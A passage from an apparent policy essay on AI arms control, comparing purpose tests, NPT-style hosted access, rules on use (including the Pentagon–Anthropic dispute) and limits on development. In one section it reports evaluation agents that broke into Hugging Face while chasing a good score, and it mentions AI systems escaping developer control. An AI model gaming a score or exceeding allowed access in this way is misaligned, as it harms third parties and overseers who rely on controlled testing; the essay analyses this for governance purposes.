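| Hard | Many | 5 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention |

Chemical and modern biological technology are the most important cases for a purpose test, but their coding is awkward. Both are graded as having civilian and weapons uses that are hard to tell apart, few uses as a weapon and many uses in the civilian economy. Despite these identical grades, chemicals are in the second row of the table and modern biotechnology is in the last.

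Vaynman and Volpe separate the chemical and biological cases by asking whether military or commercial worries mattered more in the negotiations. For chemicals, armed forces saw benefits in inspection and governments won over an old, heavily regulated industry. For biology, young companies with valuable secrets resisted. This history is plausible, but it classifies the cases partly by what happened in the negotiations, and the classification is meant to explain how negotiations turn out. If chemicals were in the last row instead, that row would contain two agreements in six episodes, including one with some of the most intrusive inspections in arms control.

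The comparison is therefore less discouraging for AI than the count of one agreement in five suggests, but frontier AI looks more like biotechnology than like the chemical industry of 1990. AI companies are young and have many secrets, and few governments inspect them routinely. AI also has many military uses, whereas small specialist units handled chemical and biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe briefly graded some technologies they had left out of the comparison, and put semiconductors and high-performance computers in the worst category.

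### A frontier model under the purpose test

Some writers think that a purpose test for AI could never work. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calls restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI "structurally impossible", because the two are identical technologies in different settings. By contrast, he rates nuclear technology as separable, thanks to enrichment levels, and chemical and biological technology as separable to some degree. (The work is a preliminary paper by one author, who wrote it with the help of AI.)

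The general purpose criterion was written for technology that is identical in different settings, such as the chlorine used in both waterworks and bombs. Inspectors need some possible evidence that would contradict a false declaration, but they don't need a distinct object for each purpose. A frontier model could pass the same test if such evidence existed and inspectors could obtain it.

An AI treaty would first have to say which uses it forbids. The Chemical Weapons Convention deliberately permits many military uses of chemicals. A similarly narrow ban for AI, such as one on designing biological weapons, would give inspectors a specific claim to test.

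For a chemical, "type" means its molecular structure, and sarin's structure suits almost no peaceful purpose. A general-purpose model has no equivalent, since the same weights can tutor a student and plan an attack. The nearest substitute is its training data. Some microbiology among billions of web pages would be consistent with a peaceful purpose, but records from a nerve-agent factory would be hard to reconcile with a model for schools. A government might reply that it needed the records to teach the model what to refuse. That could well be true, since O'Brien and colleagues gathered thousands of papers on dual-use biology to keep such material out of their models. A treaty that allowed safety research would therefore create much the same cover that defensive research provides in biology.

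Fine-tuning reveals more about a model's purpose because someone has to choose a narrow task. A homework tutor, for example, doesn't need training on the flight paths of enemy missiles. But fine-tuning can be quick, and O'Brien and colleagues retrained their small filtered models in less than a day. A state could wait to fine-tune until the inspectors had left, much as it could regrow a culture of anthrax. In computer security, even specialised fine-tuning would be little evidence of a dangerous purpose, since companies already make more permissive versions of their models for people who defend networks.

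Inspectors could compare a data centre's computing capacity with its declared work, rather than count copies of a model, which are easy to make. Suppose a ministry says that a data centre runs a tutor for one million students, each using 20,000 tokens a day. The tutor needs to process 20 billion tokens a day. If the centre could process two trillion, it would have a hundred times the necessary capacity, and the ministry would be in the position of the waterworks with 500 tonnes of chlorine.

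This test could catch a forbidden project that needed enormous computing power, such as a huge group of hacking agents running day and night, but it would miss a small one. A weapons team of 100 people who each used a million tokens a day would add only 0.5% to the tutor's load, which is less than the load changes between a school day and a holiday. A commercial provider with customers in every industry would be even harder to check, because it could find a plausible use for almost any amount of capacity.

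Information about who uses the model, and for what, would be better evidence. The OPCW advisers recommend listing signs that someone is misusing AI for chemical weapons. They suggest repeated or increasingly risky requests to chemical design tools, anonymous access for sensitive work, and rapid development of new precursors with no clear commercial or research reason. None of these is proof. A pharmaceutical company, for example, might hide its identity because it is worried about industrial spies. But together these signs would let an investigator compare what a user does with what the user claims to be doing, as an inspector can check whether a tank of chlorine is being used as claimed.

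The advisers are thinking of national authorities watching companies and individuals. When the government itself is the suspect, it controls the logs and can choose which ones to show. Finding the model inside a missile or on a weapons laboratory's network would be strong evidence against a peaceful declaration, but the government could run the same weights in any other building with enough chips.

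The purpose test can be applied to a frontier model, so Dasdan's "impossible" is too strong as a claim about the rule. His claim that inspectors could not verify AI development is harder to answer, because most of the evidence contradicting a claimed peaceful purpose would be in the suspect state's own records. The test would probably catch careless companies and very large projects more often than a small government programme. Monitoring large training runs might show inspectors which models exist, but not what their owners later do with them.

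An older case suggests how much access inspectors would need. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production in Germany, where many of the roughly 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe describe how Allied inspectors had to separate machinery for general use from machinery meant especially for war material, such as lathes for making guns. Many machines could do both kinds of work, and the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway development. The inspectors had to return repeatedly without warning to see what the machines were making. Germany accepted this because it had lost the war, and neither the United States nor China is in that position.

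## Supplying a service while withholding the technology

A purpose test needs evidence that could contradict a false declaration. From the late 1950s, American and Soviet engineers tried to use nuclear explosives for civil works such as digging harbours and releasing natural gas from rock. Examining the device could not show whether its declared purpose was true, because a peaceful nuclear explosive and a weapon were the same thing. The NPT's negotiators therefore forbade non-nuclear states to own any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, and promised that the nuclear states would make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to them.

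### Explosives for canals and gas wells

The American programme, Project Plowshare, carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. One of them, in Nevada in 1962, moved 12 million tons of earth and spread radioactive fallout. Three others were meant to increase the flow of natural gas, but the gas came out radioactive. The Soviet programme was larger, with about 124 explosions, and had some practical successes. In 1966 Soviet engineers used a 30-kiloton explosion, about twice as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, to seal a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been out of control for three years.

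A West German professor proposed flooding Egypt's Qattara Depression, a desert basin below sea level, through a canal that would have taken 213 nuclear explosives of at least a megaton each to dig. A government that owned these explosives would have had a nuclear arsenal until it used them, and if it had built them itself, it could have built more.

Articles I and II of the NPT therefore cover "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, and Article V offers non-nuclear members compensation. In the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, members undertake to make the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available to non-nuclear members without discrimination and under international observation. The charge for the devices must be "as low as possible" and exclude research and development costs. Non-nuclear members could get the service through an international body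 in which they were adequately represented, or by direct agreement with a nuclear state.

### How Article V fell into disuse

The IAEA prepared guidelines for observing peaceful explosions and procedures for answering requests, which are reprinted in Shaker (2016). But no non-nuclear state ever received an explosion under Article V.

In May 1974 India set off an underground nuclear explosion with a device it had built itself, and called the test peaceful. India had not joined the NPT, so it had not promised to forgo building nuclear explosives. Whatever its government intended, the test showed that India could make a bomb.

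Six weeks later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. They also needed a rule for peaceful explosions, because otherwise either could have tested a larger weapon and claimed the explosion was for a peaceful purpose, such as digging a canal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET)*, they signed the resulting treaty on 28 May 1976, and it came into force in 1990. It set the same limit for each peaceful explosion.

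*Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, which includes a briefing paper for American allies, explains why peaceful explosions had the same size limit as weapons tests. The negotiators had looked hard for a way to permit larger peaceful explosions without helping anyone design weapons, and had found none. The two governments therefore counted any explosion at a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and required any explosion elsewhere to be peaceful. Because the limit was the same, mislabeling an explosion would not allow a larger one. They also agreed that testing a new explosive during its development was not a "peaceful application".

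Some projects needed several explosions close together, which distant seismometers could not measure separately. The treaty therefore required closer observation of larger projects:

| Planned total yield | How the other side checks |
|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | Data from the state carrying out the project, and its own distant sensors |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Observers on site, if both governments agree that they are needed |
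| 150 to 500 kilotons | Observers on site, who may measure each explosion |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons | The same, plus seismometers on site to detect a hidden extra explosion |

The State Department called this the first time the Soviet Union had accepted on-site observation on its own territory. The observers' task was to measure an explosion's yield at an announced place and time, so they did not have to judge what the technology was for.

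The treaty also allowed each country to carry out explosions in other states at their request, as the non-profit NTI notes. By then there was little reason to ask, because ordinary explosives were cheaper for nearly every job once planners counted the cost of dealing with radioactivity. The American public had also turned against Plowshare. The United States cancelled it in 1977, and the Soviet Union ended its programme in 1988. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones.

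### Separating the benefit from possession

When negotiators cannot separate a peaceful version of a technology from a dangerous one, they can still let others benefit from it without possessing it. Under Article V, the customer would have got a canal while the nuclear state kept control of the device until it exploded. The customer's intentions would hardly have mattered, since it would never have held anything it could turn into a weapon.

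The AI counterpart is hosted access. A state would agree not to train frontier models or hold their weights, and in return its citizens could send requests to a model running elsewhere. Inspectors would then only need to check that the state had no frontier model of its own, rather than work out what it was using one for.

This separation is less complete than it was for explosives, because a customer can misuse a model's answers or use them for distillation, whereas a canal cannot be turned into a bomb. The host would still need filters and checks on users. Hosting does prevent the customer from removing those safeguards or running unlimited copies.

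Hosting could limit how many states have frontier models. Like the safeguards on deployed models, though, it does not restrain the supplier, much as Article V left the nuclear states with their bombs.

Two existing proposals resemble this arrangement but don't fully adopt it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow only members to own or operate AI infrastructure that could be dangerous without international supervision. Members would keep their own chips in declared, monitored facilities. Non-members could still rent chips in member states over the internet under the same monitoring, although, according to the commentary, members could also ban this and non-members' access to models. The rule gives states a reason to join, but it doesn't oblige members to supply a service, as Article V did.

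The other proposal is the "AI cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe describe in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection with RAND. Only outsiders that wanted advanced military AI from the cartel's members would have to adopt its markings for military systems. The cartel would not ration access to civilian AI or require anyone to give up training models.

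Vaynman and Volpe doubt that leading states could withhold AI, because they think development is too widely spread. They point out that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American controls on chips. The draft treaty's commentary is more optimistic because it looks at hardware, where the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors. Both views can be right, since chips are much easier to withhold than trained weights. But a state has little reason to give up training in exchange for hosted access if it can download a model nearly as good, and open-weight models have recently been only months behind the frontier.

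### What the customer gives up

The host could supply a finished model's answers, or it could rent out chips and let customers run models they choose. Renting chips gives customers more freedom, but the host has to check that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training.

The operator of an ordinary hosted service can read the requests, which is a particular problem for cyber defence. A state that wanted a hosted model to find flaws in its power grid's software would have to send the code to the host. If the host's government were a rival, it could learn of a flaw at the same time as the owner and exploit it before anyone repaired it.

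A customer that never holds the weights can't examine them for hidden behaviour either. It could ask test questions, but these might not reveal that the host had given foreigners a weaker model. It also couldn't freely adapt the model to its own language and laws. The host could fine-tune a version for the customer, but would then see the training data and have to make sure that the changes did not weaken the safeguards.

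Military use is harder still, because the host might forbid it, or cut it off in a crisis that put the two governments on opposite sides. A state with a close ally among the hosts might accept that risk, as many non-nuclear states rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. A state without such an ally would give up a means of defence in return for mainly civilian benefits.

Both the company that runs the model and the government that regulates it can cut off access, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026. This is partly deliberate. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that rewards discourage attacks best when the benefits are ongoing but depend on good behaviour. Hosted access fits this description well because a state caught training a secret model could lose its service the same day. But a host could also cut off a customer that had broken no rule, for example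 to win a trade dispute. Mueller warns that states can end mutually beneficial exchanges.

### Dependence and unequal rights

The NPT already gives its members unequal rights. Non-nuclear members must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities, while the nuclear states accept inspection voluntarily. The 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000) calls for more inspection of peaceful facilities in the nuclear states, but still under the voluntary agreements.

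The draft treaty is more equal in that its limits on training also apply to the United States and China, but less equal in how it is governed. Those two countries would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. Both would also have to approve any transfer of equipment for making AI chips. A third country's hospitals could depend on rules that the country had little say in.

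Supporters of hosted access can reply that the supplier need not run the service alone. Who operates the model makes a considerable difference:

| Operator | Who could read requests | Who could stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| A company in the supplier state | The company, and perhaps its government | The company or its government |
| An international body | The body's staff | Its governing council, or the state where the data centre stands |
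| The customer state, under inspection | Mainly the customer | Whoever controls a remote shut-off, if there is one |

International operation is closest to what Article V promised. No single government would have the authority to cut off a customer, but the country hosting a data centre could still disconnect the power or send in the police. The operator would therefore need sites in several countries that were unlikely to act together, and each site would need spare capacity to take over from another. The operator would also need the weights of a frontier model, and neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to hand over its best one.

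Guaranteed supply has a precedent in nuclear fuel. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Uranium suits such a guarantee because it can be stored, and a power station can run for a year or more between deliveries. A model's answers cannot be stockpiled before people ask the questions. The nearest equivalent would be a copy of the weights held by a neutral body, with enough chips to run it if the supplier withdrew. A treaty could also require a year's notice before any cut-off, except after a proven violation, which would at least give the customer time to find another supplier.

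Local hosting under inspection would best keep a country's requests secret, because they would not have to leave the country. The draft treaty gives its members something like this, with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and possibly controls built into the chips. But a government that has the weights in a building on its own territory is close to possessing them, and could expel the inspectors and seize the building.

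A remote shut-off could make such a seizure useless. The draft includes one among its possible verification methods and would give control of it to the Executive Council, which acts by consensus. That would protect customers from a cut-off by Washington or Beijing alone, but it would also let either block action against a friendly state that had cheated. Customers would still be dependent, because the switch could stop legitimate use as well as misuse. The technology isn't ready either. The draft's commentary estimates that chip controls able to resist secret tampering by a state would take another two to five years to develop.

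### The scale of demand

Article V is poor evidence that a promise of this kind would hold, because nobody ever called on the nuclear states to keep it. Demand for AI, by contrast, is already large and comes from whole populations. If a country of 50 million people had 10 million daily users who each needed 20,000 tokens a day, it would use 200 billion tokens a day, and fifty such countries would use 10 trillion. If the host ran short of chips, its government would be under pressure to serve its own citizens first. The draft treaty would also let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so a promise of supply would need a rule for sharing out the chips.

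Price would also be a harder problem than it was under Article V, which could exclude the cost of research from the price because the nuclear states' weapons programmes had already paid for most of it. AI companies expect to recover their research costs by selling access. If a treaty made them charge foreign customers only for running the model, taxpayers in the supplier states would probably have to pay for developing it.

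An interruption would also do more damage with a hosted AI model than with nuclear excavation. If a nuclear excavation had fallen through, the country would have had to wait for its canal or dig it some other way. Losing a hosted model would immediately disrupt the hospitals, tax offices and factories that the country had built it into.

As a service, AI has one advantage over nuclear explosives. Every peaceful explosion could also yield information about weapons, so the service could not continue under a treaty that banned testing. A host can keep running an existing model without training a new one, so hosted access could continue even if every state, including the suppliers, stopped frontier training.

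## Regulating applications and leaving development free

Hosted access would require most countries to give up frontier models of their own. Rules on use would let every country build, own and sell any model, and would forbid only certain uses. A treaty of this kind needs no exemption for peaceful uses because it doesn't restrict the technology itself. Governments already treat most general-purpose goods this way. They don't license steel mills according to whether the steel will end up in bridges or rifles, but they do regulate who may own a rifle and how owners may use it.

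### The case for rules on use

In an AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model for AI, first because AI has much wider uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI could end up in nearly every industry. They expect even most military AI to support decisions rather than fire weapons. In June 2025 they considered it uncertain whether models could really help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. They add that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, but governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons.

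The comparison with degrees is clever but limited. A physicist takes years to train, can refuse to help and can work on only one project at a time, whereas a model's weights can be copied in minutes and all the copies can work at once.

Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that anyone can withhold AI for long. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. On this view, export controls slow the spread of the technology but don't stop it.

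The last difference Horowitz and Kahn draw between nuclear weapons and AI is in strategic value. Even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, but a slightly better model makes an army only slightly better. A treaty that denied states the best model would leave them with others that could do most of the same work. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Much of their case depends on that judgement, because regulators can learn from small failures before large ones occur if danger rises gradually, but may not get the chance if it jumps.

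They would leave AI regulation to the bodies that already oversee product safety, bank lending and weapons testing. Their templates for international rules include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The advantage over the other approaches considered so far is that a banking regulator, for example, knows what an unfair loan decision looks like and can demand the bank's records, without needing to know whether the same model could also design a toxin.

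But regulators of this kind need a product with a stated purpose. Aviation authorities can certify an aircraft before it carries passengers because they know what it is for. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that developers and governments seldom specify an AI system's precise application, which safety engineers need to know before they can judge whether the system is safe enough. An aviation authority could test an autopilot built on a frontier model, but no sector's regulator would be responsible for the model itself.

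The law of armed conflict offers another argument for regulating use. Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that a weapon's legality under this law depends on its intended use and foreseeable effects, not its hardware. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that acquires a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Both computer code and a commercial product that an army adapts can count as weapons under this test.

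Regulating use also covers dangerous systems that are not frontier models. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on chips roughly a fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip. They also describe Zhousidun, an image dataset of Chinese origin for training software to spot the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A rule about how armies choose targets would apply to both, but a treaty limited to frontier models would not.

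However, Gupta and Reddie define AI weaponisation by a system's "objective immediate capability" to cause harm as well as by its use, because they consider intent hard to prove and insufficient for prevention. Under this definition, a model that can write exploits for unknown flaws is weaponised, whatever its developer intended. Claude Mythos Preview would qualify even while a hospital used it to repair its software. Gupta and Reddie would also require companies to show, before deploying or exporting advanced capabilities, that these don't materially increase risk.

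### Agreements that limit conduct

States have sometimes limited how they use a technology without limiting the technology itself. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of collisions and near misses between their warships. It set rules for manoeuvring close to the other side's ships and required warnings of dangerous manoeuvres, but did not limit the number or type of ships. Klyman and Piliero think this made the agreement more durable, because new ships did not make its rules obsolete.

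Their other example from the Cold War is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It lets states build powerful rockets and satellites but forbids them to put nuclear weapons in orbit or military bases on the Moon. It also holds each state responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their developers, even if the treaty did not specify how.

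The closest precedent for AI is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi, which covered only cyber theft for commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying on each other's governments, and both countries kept their hacking tools.

The pledge's results were disappointing. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by groups based in China. The pledge may have reduced theft for a while, but it is hard to say how much because the fall had begun about a year before it. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets from companies in many countries in association with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said China had broken its promise, which China denied, and the pledge had no procedure for settling the dispute.

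The two agreements differ mostly in how visible violations are. When a Soviet destroyer cut across an American ship's bow, the American crew saw it happen and knew whose destroyer it was. A company may not notice for years that someone has copied its files, and then has to work out who did it. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Violations of that promise would be closer to the second case, because a government that posts propaganda through thousands of false accounts is trying to make it look like the work of ordinary people.

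Klyman and Piliero also go beyond regulating conduct, suggesting two measures that would apply before anyone had used a model. Governments would adapt the naval warnings to tell each other when they begin a large training run, and developers would assess a model's risks in a secure facility before selling it.

### The European Union's combination

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 combines rules on use with rules on models. It bans a few practices, such as "social scoring", which means treating people worse because of unrelated behaviour or predicted personality. It labels other uses high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets credit. Providers of such systems must manage their risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most other uses are unrestricted or carry only a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

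Because a general-purpose system has no single purpose, the law shifts responsibility to whoever chooses how to use it. For example, a company that turns a chatbot that was not high-risk into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

The drafters evidently did not think regulating applications was enough for the largest models. A separate chapter requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if every customer has a harmless purpose.

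The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A frontier model on sale to the public remains subject to the Act's civilian rules when an army also buys it, but the army's own system is exempt. The exclusion makes sense for the EU, whose members remain responsible for their own national security. The same exclusion in an arms control agreement would exempt the uses that rival states most want to limit. The Act shows that a legislature can regulate both uses and models, but it does not show whether states would accept either kind of rule for their armed forces.

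### Military use of commercial models

A rule on use can bind a government only if someone can find out how that government uses its models. In 2024, the American armed forces began using Claude in connection with military operations, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.) In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses.

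Information about particular operations comes mainly from leaks. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. Anthropic's rules forbade using Claude to help with violence, but the company said it could not comment on any specific operation.

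Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, describes a later, larger case, citing another Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during its strikes on Iran. Olson notes that the same model can help someone draft a marketing email. A Washington Post article, summarised by Reuters in The News, reported that Claude was used within the Maven Smart System, targeting software built by Palantir. Three people familiar with the system said it was helping to provide and prioritise targets.

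These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources and on two newspapers, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

Even an inspector with full access might struggle to tell which use broke a rule. Defense One (2026) stresses that Claude is one part of a much larger targeting system. A model might summarise intercepted messages, other software might rank the buildings mentioned in them, and an officer might approve the strike. A ban on "AI that selects targets" could cover all of these steps or none of them.

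The pace also makes human control hard to judge. According to Reuters' summary, American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer reviewing them in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each, while a hundred officers working in parallel could have spent more than two hours on each. The number of strikes doesn't show which scenario is closer to the truth, and the records that would are secret.

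### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US defence department to two limits on how it could use the company's models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its contracts with the department had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for defence but thought current models were too unreliable for them. The department said it would contract only with companies that allowed "any lawful use".

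The two sides claimed to want nearly the same thing. The department had said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or to remove humans from targeting decisions, and Fortune (2026) observed that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic said that the department's last compromise came with legal wording that would let the department ignore the limits at will.

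On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The strikes on Iran began within hours of Trump's order, when Claude was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI quickly signed a deal with the Pentagon and that xAI reached one to put its Grok model on classified systems.

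Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic, and the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge argued that a contractor who openly enforces restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

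The Washington court's reasoning matters for any plan to enforce rules through the supplier. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, and it cited cases in which the model had refused tasks. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority reasoned that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no later access to the model. A usage limit that a developer trains into a model's weights can therefore count as a security risk under American law.

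Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so. For now, Anthropic's victory in California stands, but the Pentagon can exclude the company from defence contracts under the law that the Washington court considered.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a serious argument for the government's side. It holds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter vital technology creates an operational risk even without meaning to. One can accept this and still think the designation was punitive. Either way, a treaty could not depend on companies to hold their governments to its rules, because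 a government can replace a company that objects, as the Pentagon did within days.

The episode is weaker evidence on whether governments would accept limits from each other. The Pentagon objected to a private company setting the limits. "Any lawful use" leaves them to the law, which a treaty would change once a state had ratified it and written it into domestic law. Negotiators would still have to agree on definitions, though, and if a government and its own supplier could not agree on what "autonomous" means, two rival governments would find it harder.

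### Stopping harm after it starts

A rule on use normally comes into play once the use has begun. Suppose that others take a time *d* to discover a forbidden use and a further time *r* to stop it, and that the harm becomes irreversible after a time *h*. Enforcement can prevent the irreversible part only if

*d* + *r* < *h*

When a bank's software unfairly rejects loan applicants, *h* is long. A regulator that discovers the problem after a year can still make the bank change the software and compensate the applicants. Some people will have lost a house they wanted, but the damage stops growing when the bank switches the software off.

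For an epidemic, *h* may be days. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month. Investigators who traced a virus to someone's use of a model 30 days after the virus was released could close that user's account, but they could not undo the spread. Cyberattacks fall in between. A power company can usually restore service, but patients may die during the outage, and no one can undo the theft of secrets.

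Supporters of rules on use can reply that laws against murder also come too late for the victim, and that this is no reason to ban kitchen knives. The threat of punishment prevents many murders, and it could prevent many misuses of AI. This is a good reply when potential offenders expect to be caught and care about the consequences. It is weaker when the offender is a terrorist who plans to die or a government that expects to deny everything, or when a single offender could start a pandemic.

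### Harm without a hostile user

Deterrence also assumes that somebody decides to cause the harm, but nobody did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills, a use that almost any treaty would permit and most would encourage. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, in pursuit of a good score on the evaluation. METR, which investigated independently and published its findings in August, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked.

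In this case *d* was longer than the attack, and anyone applying a purpose-based rule would have found no bad purpose. The damage was limited, though, and one incident doesn't show that a system could cause a catastrophe in this way.

A treaty could make a state liable for any attack by its companies' models, regardless of their purpose, as the Outer Space Treaty does for damage caused by spacecraft. This liability would give developers and governments a strong reason to be careful. It would work best for harms that leave someone able to claim compensation and someone able to pay it.

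A treaty could also set rules for how developers isolate models during tests. But these agents were not part of any finished product, and their developer was still finding out what they could do, so a rule that covered the test would regulate development. Proponents of leaving development free would have to decide whether training and testing count as "use". If they don't count, the treaty would not cover the Hugging Face attack, but counting them would mean development is no longer free.

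### Separate models for armed forces

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, suggest that military AI may need to be separate from commercial models. They argue that policy has focused on the hypothetical use of AI to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while armies were already using AI for surveillance and targeting. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data to help choose targets in Gaza. None of these is a general-purpose model, but Khlaaf and colleagues fear that commercial models will spread the ability to target people this way, because developers train them on vast amounts of ordinary people's data.

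They would separate the data as well as the models. Governments would restrict the use of personal information in training, so that a commercial model could not help a foreign army find and track people. Armed forces would record where their models' data and human labour came from, to reduce the risk of deliberately hidden flaws. Governments would also study whether they could build military models without starting from commercial ones.

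Khlaaf and colleagues propose separation to protect civilians and secure military systems, but it would also help arms control inspectors. If armies could use only models they had built for themselves, finding Claude or Grok on a military network would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to establish what an officer had asked it. Like the watermarks that Vaynman and Volpe propose, the rule would create a difference between military and civilian AI that the technology itself lacks.

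The rule would burden armed forces, because a state would have to train a second frontier model for them or give them a weaker one. The Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction by replacing one commercial supplier with others. States could hide secret copies as easily as before. Separation also would not make the military model less dangerous. Khlaaf and colleagues admit that exclusively military models would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could observe their answers might still extract information from them.

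Personal data is also a poor proxy for most of the dangers. A model with no information about private individuals could not easily compile a list of people to kill, but it could still break into a network or help a virologist. Khlaaf and colleagues called the chemical and biological dangers hypothetical in 2024, before models did as well as they now do on virology questions and simulated networks. Surveillance and targeting remain the best-documented military uses, and separation suits them better than it suits weapons research.

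### Where rules on use are enough

Rules on use work best when an identifiable organisation uses a model openly, keeps records and can compensate for any damage. These conditions hold in much of the economy, including lending, hiring, medicine and transport. Horowitz and Kahn are right that a new international inspectorate would add little there.

| Harm | Tracing it to a user | Repair | What rules on use can do |
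|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair loan or hiring decisions | Usually possible from company records | Mostly possible | Enough, if regulators have access |
| State theft of business secrets | Slow and disputed | Partial | Deter some of it |
| Unlawful military targeting | Difficult without classified records | Impossible for the dead | Set limits, but rivals cannot easily check them |
| Attack on a power grid | Often possible, but slow | Mostly possible | Deter some attackers |
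| Engineered epidemic | May never succeed | Impossible | Too late once the virus is out |
| System that escapes its developer's control | There may be no user to blame | Possibly impossible | Too late, unless the rules also cover testing |

A rule meant to prevent an epidemic or the harm from an escaped AI system has to take effect before the harmful act. For epidemics, it could apply when somebody buys laboratory supplies, since existing controls on DNA synthesis and dangerous microbes apply regardless of how the buyer learned to use them. That would stop some attacks without restricting AI development. An escaped system already has the computers it runs on, so there is no comparable supplier to regulate.

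## Restricting development whatever its purpose

Where rules on use come too late, an agreement could restrict the developer before the model has any users. Arms control has a precedent in the NPT, which *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes as aimed at the development phase because it tries to keep states from getting the technology behind the weapon. The argument for doing the same with AI has become more pressing as companies have gained influence. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that frontier laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules.

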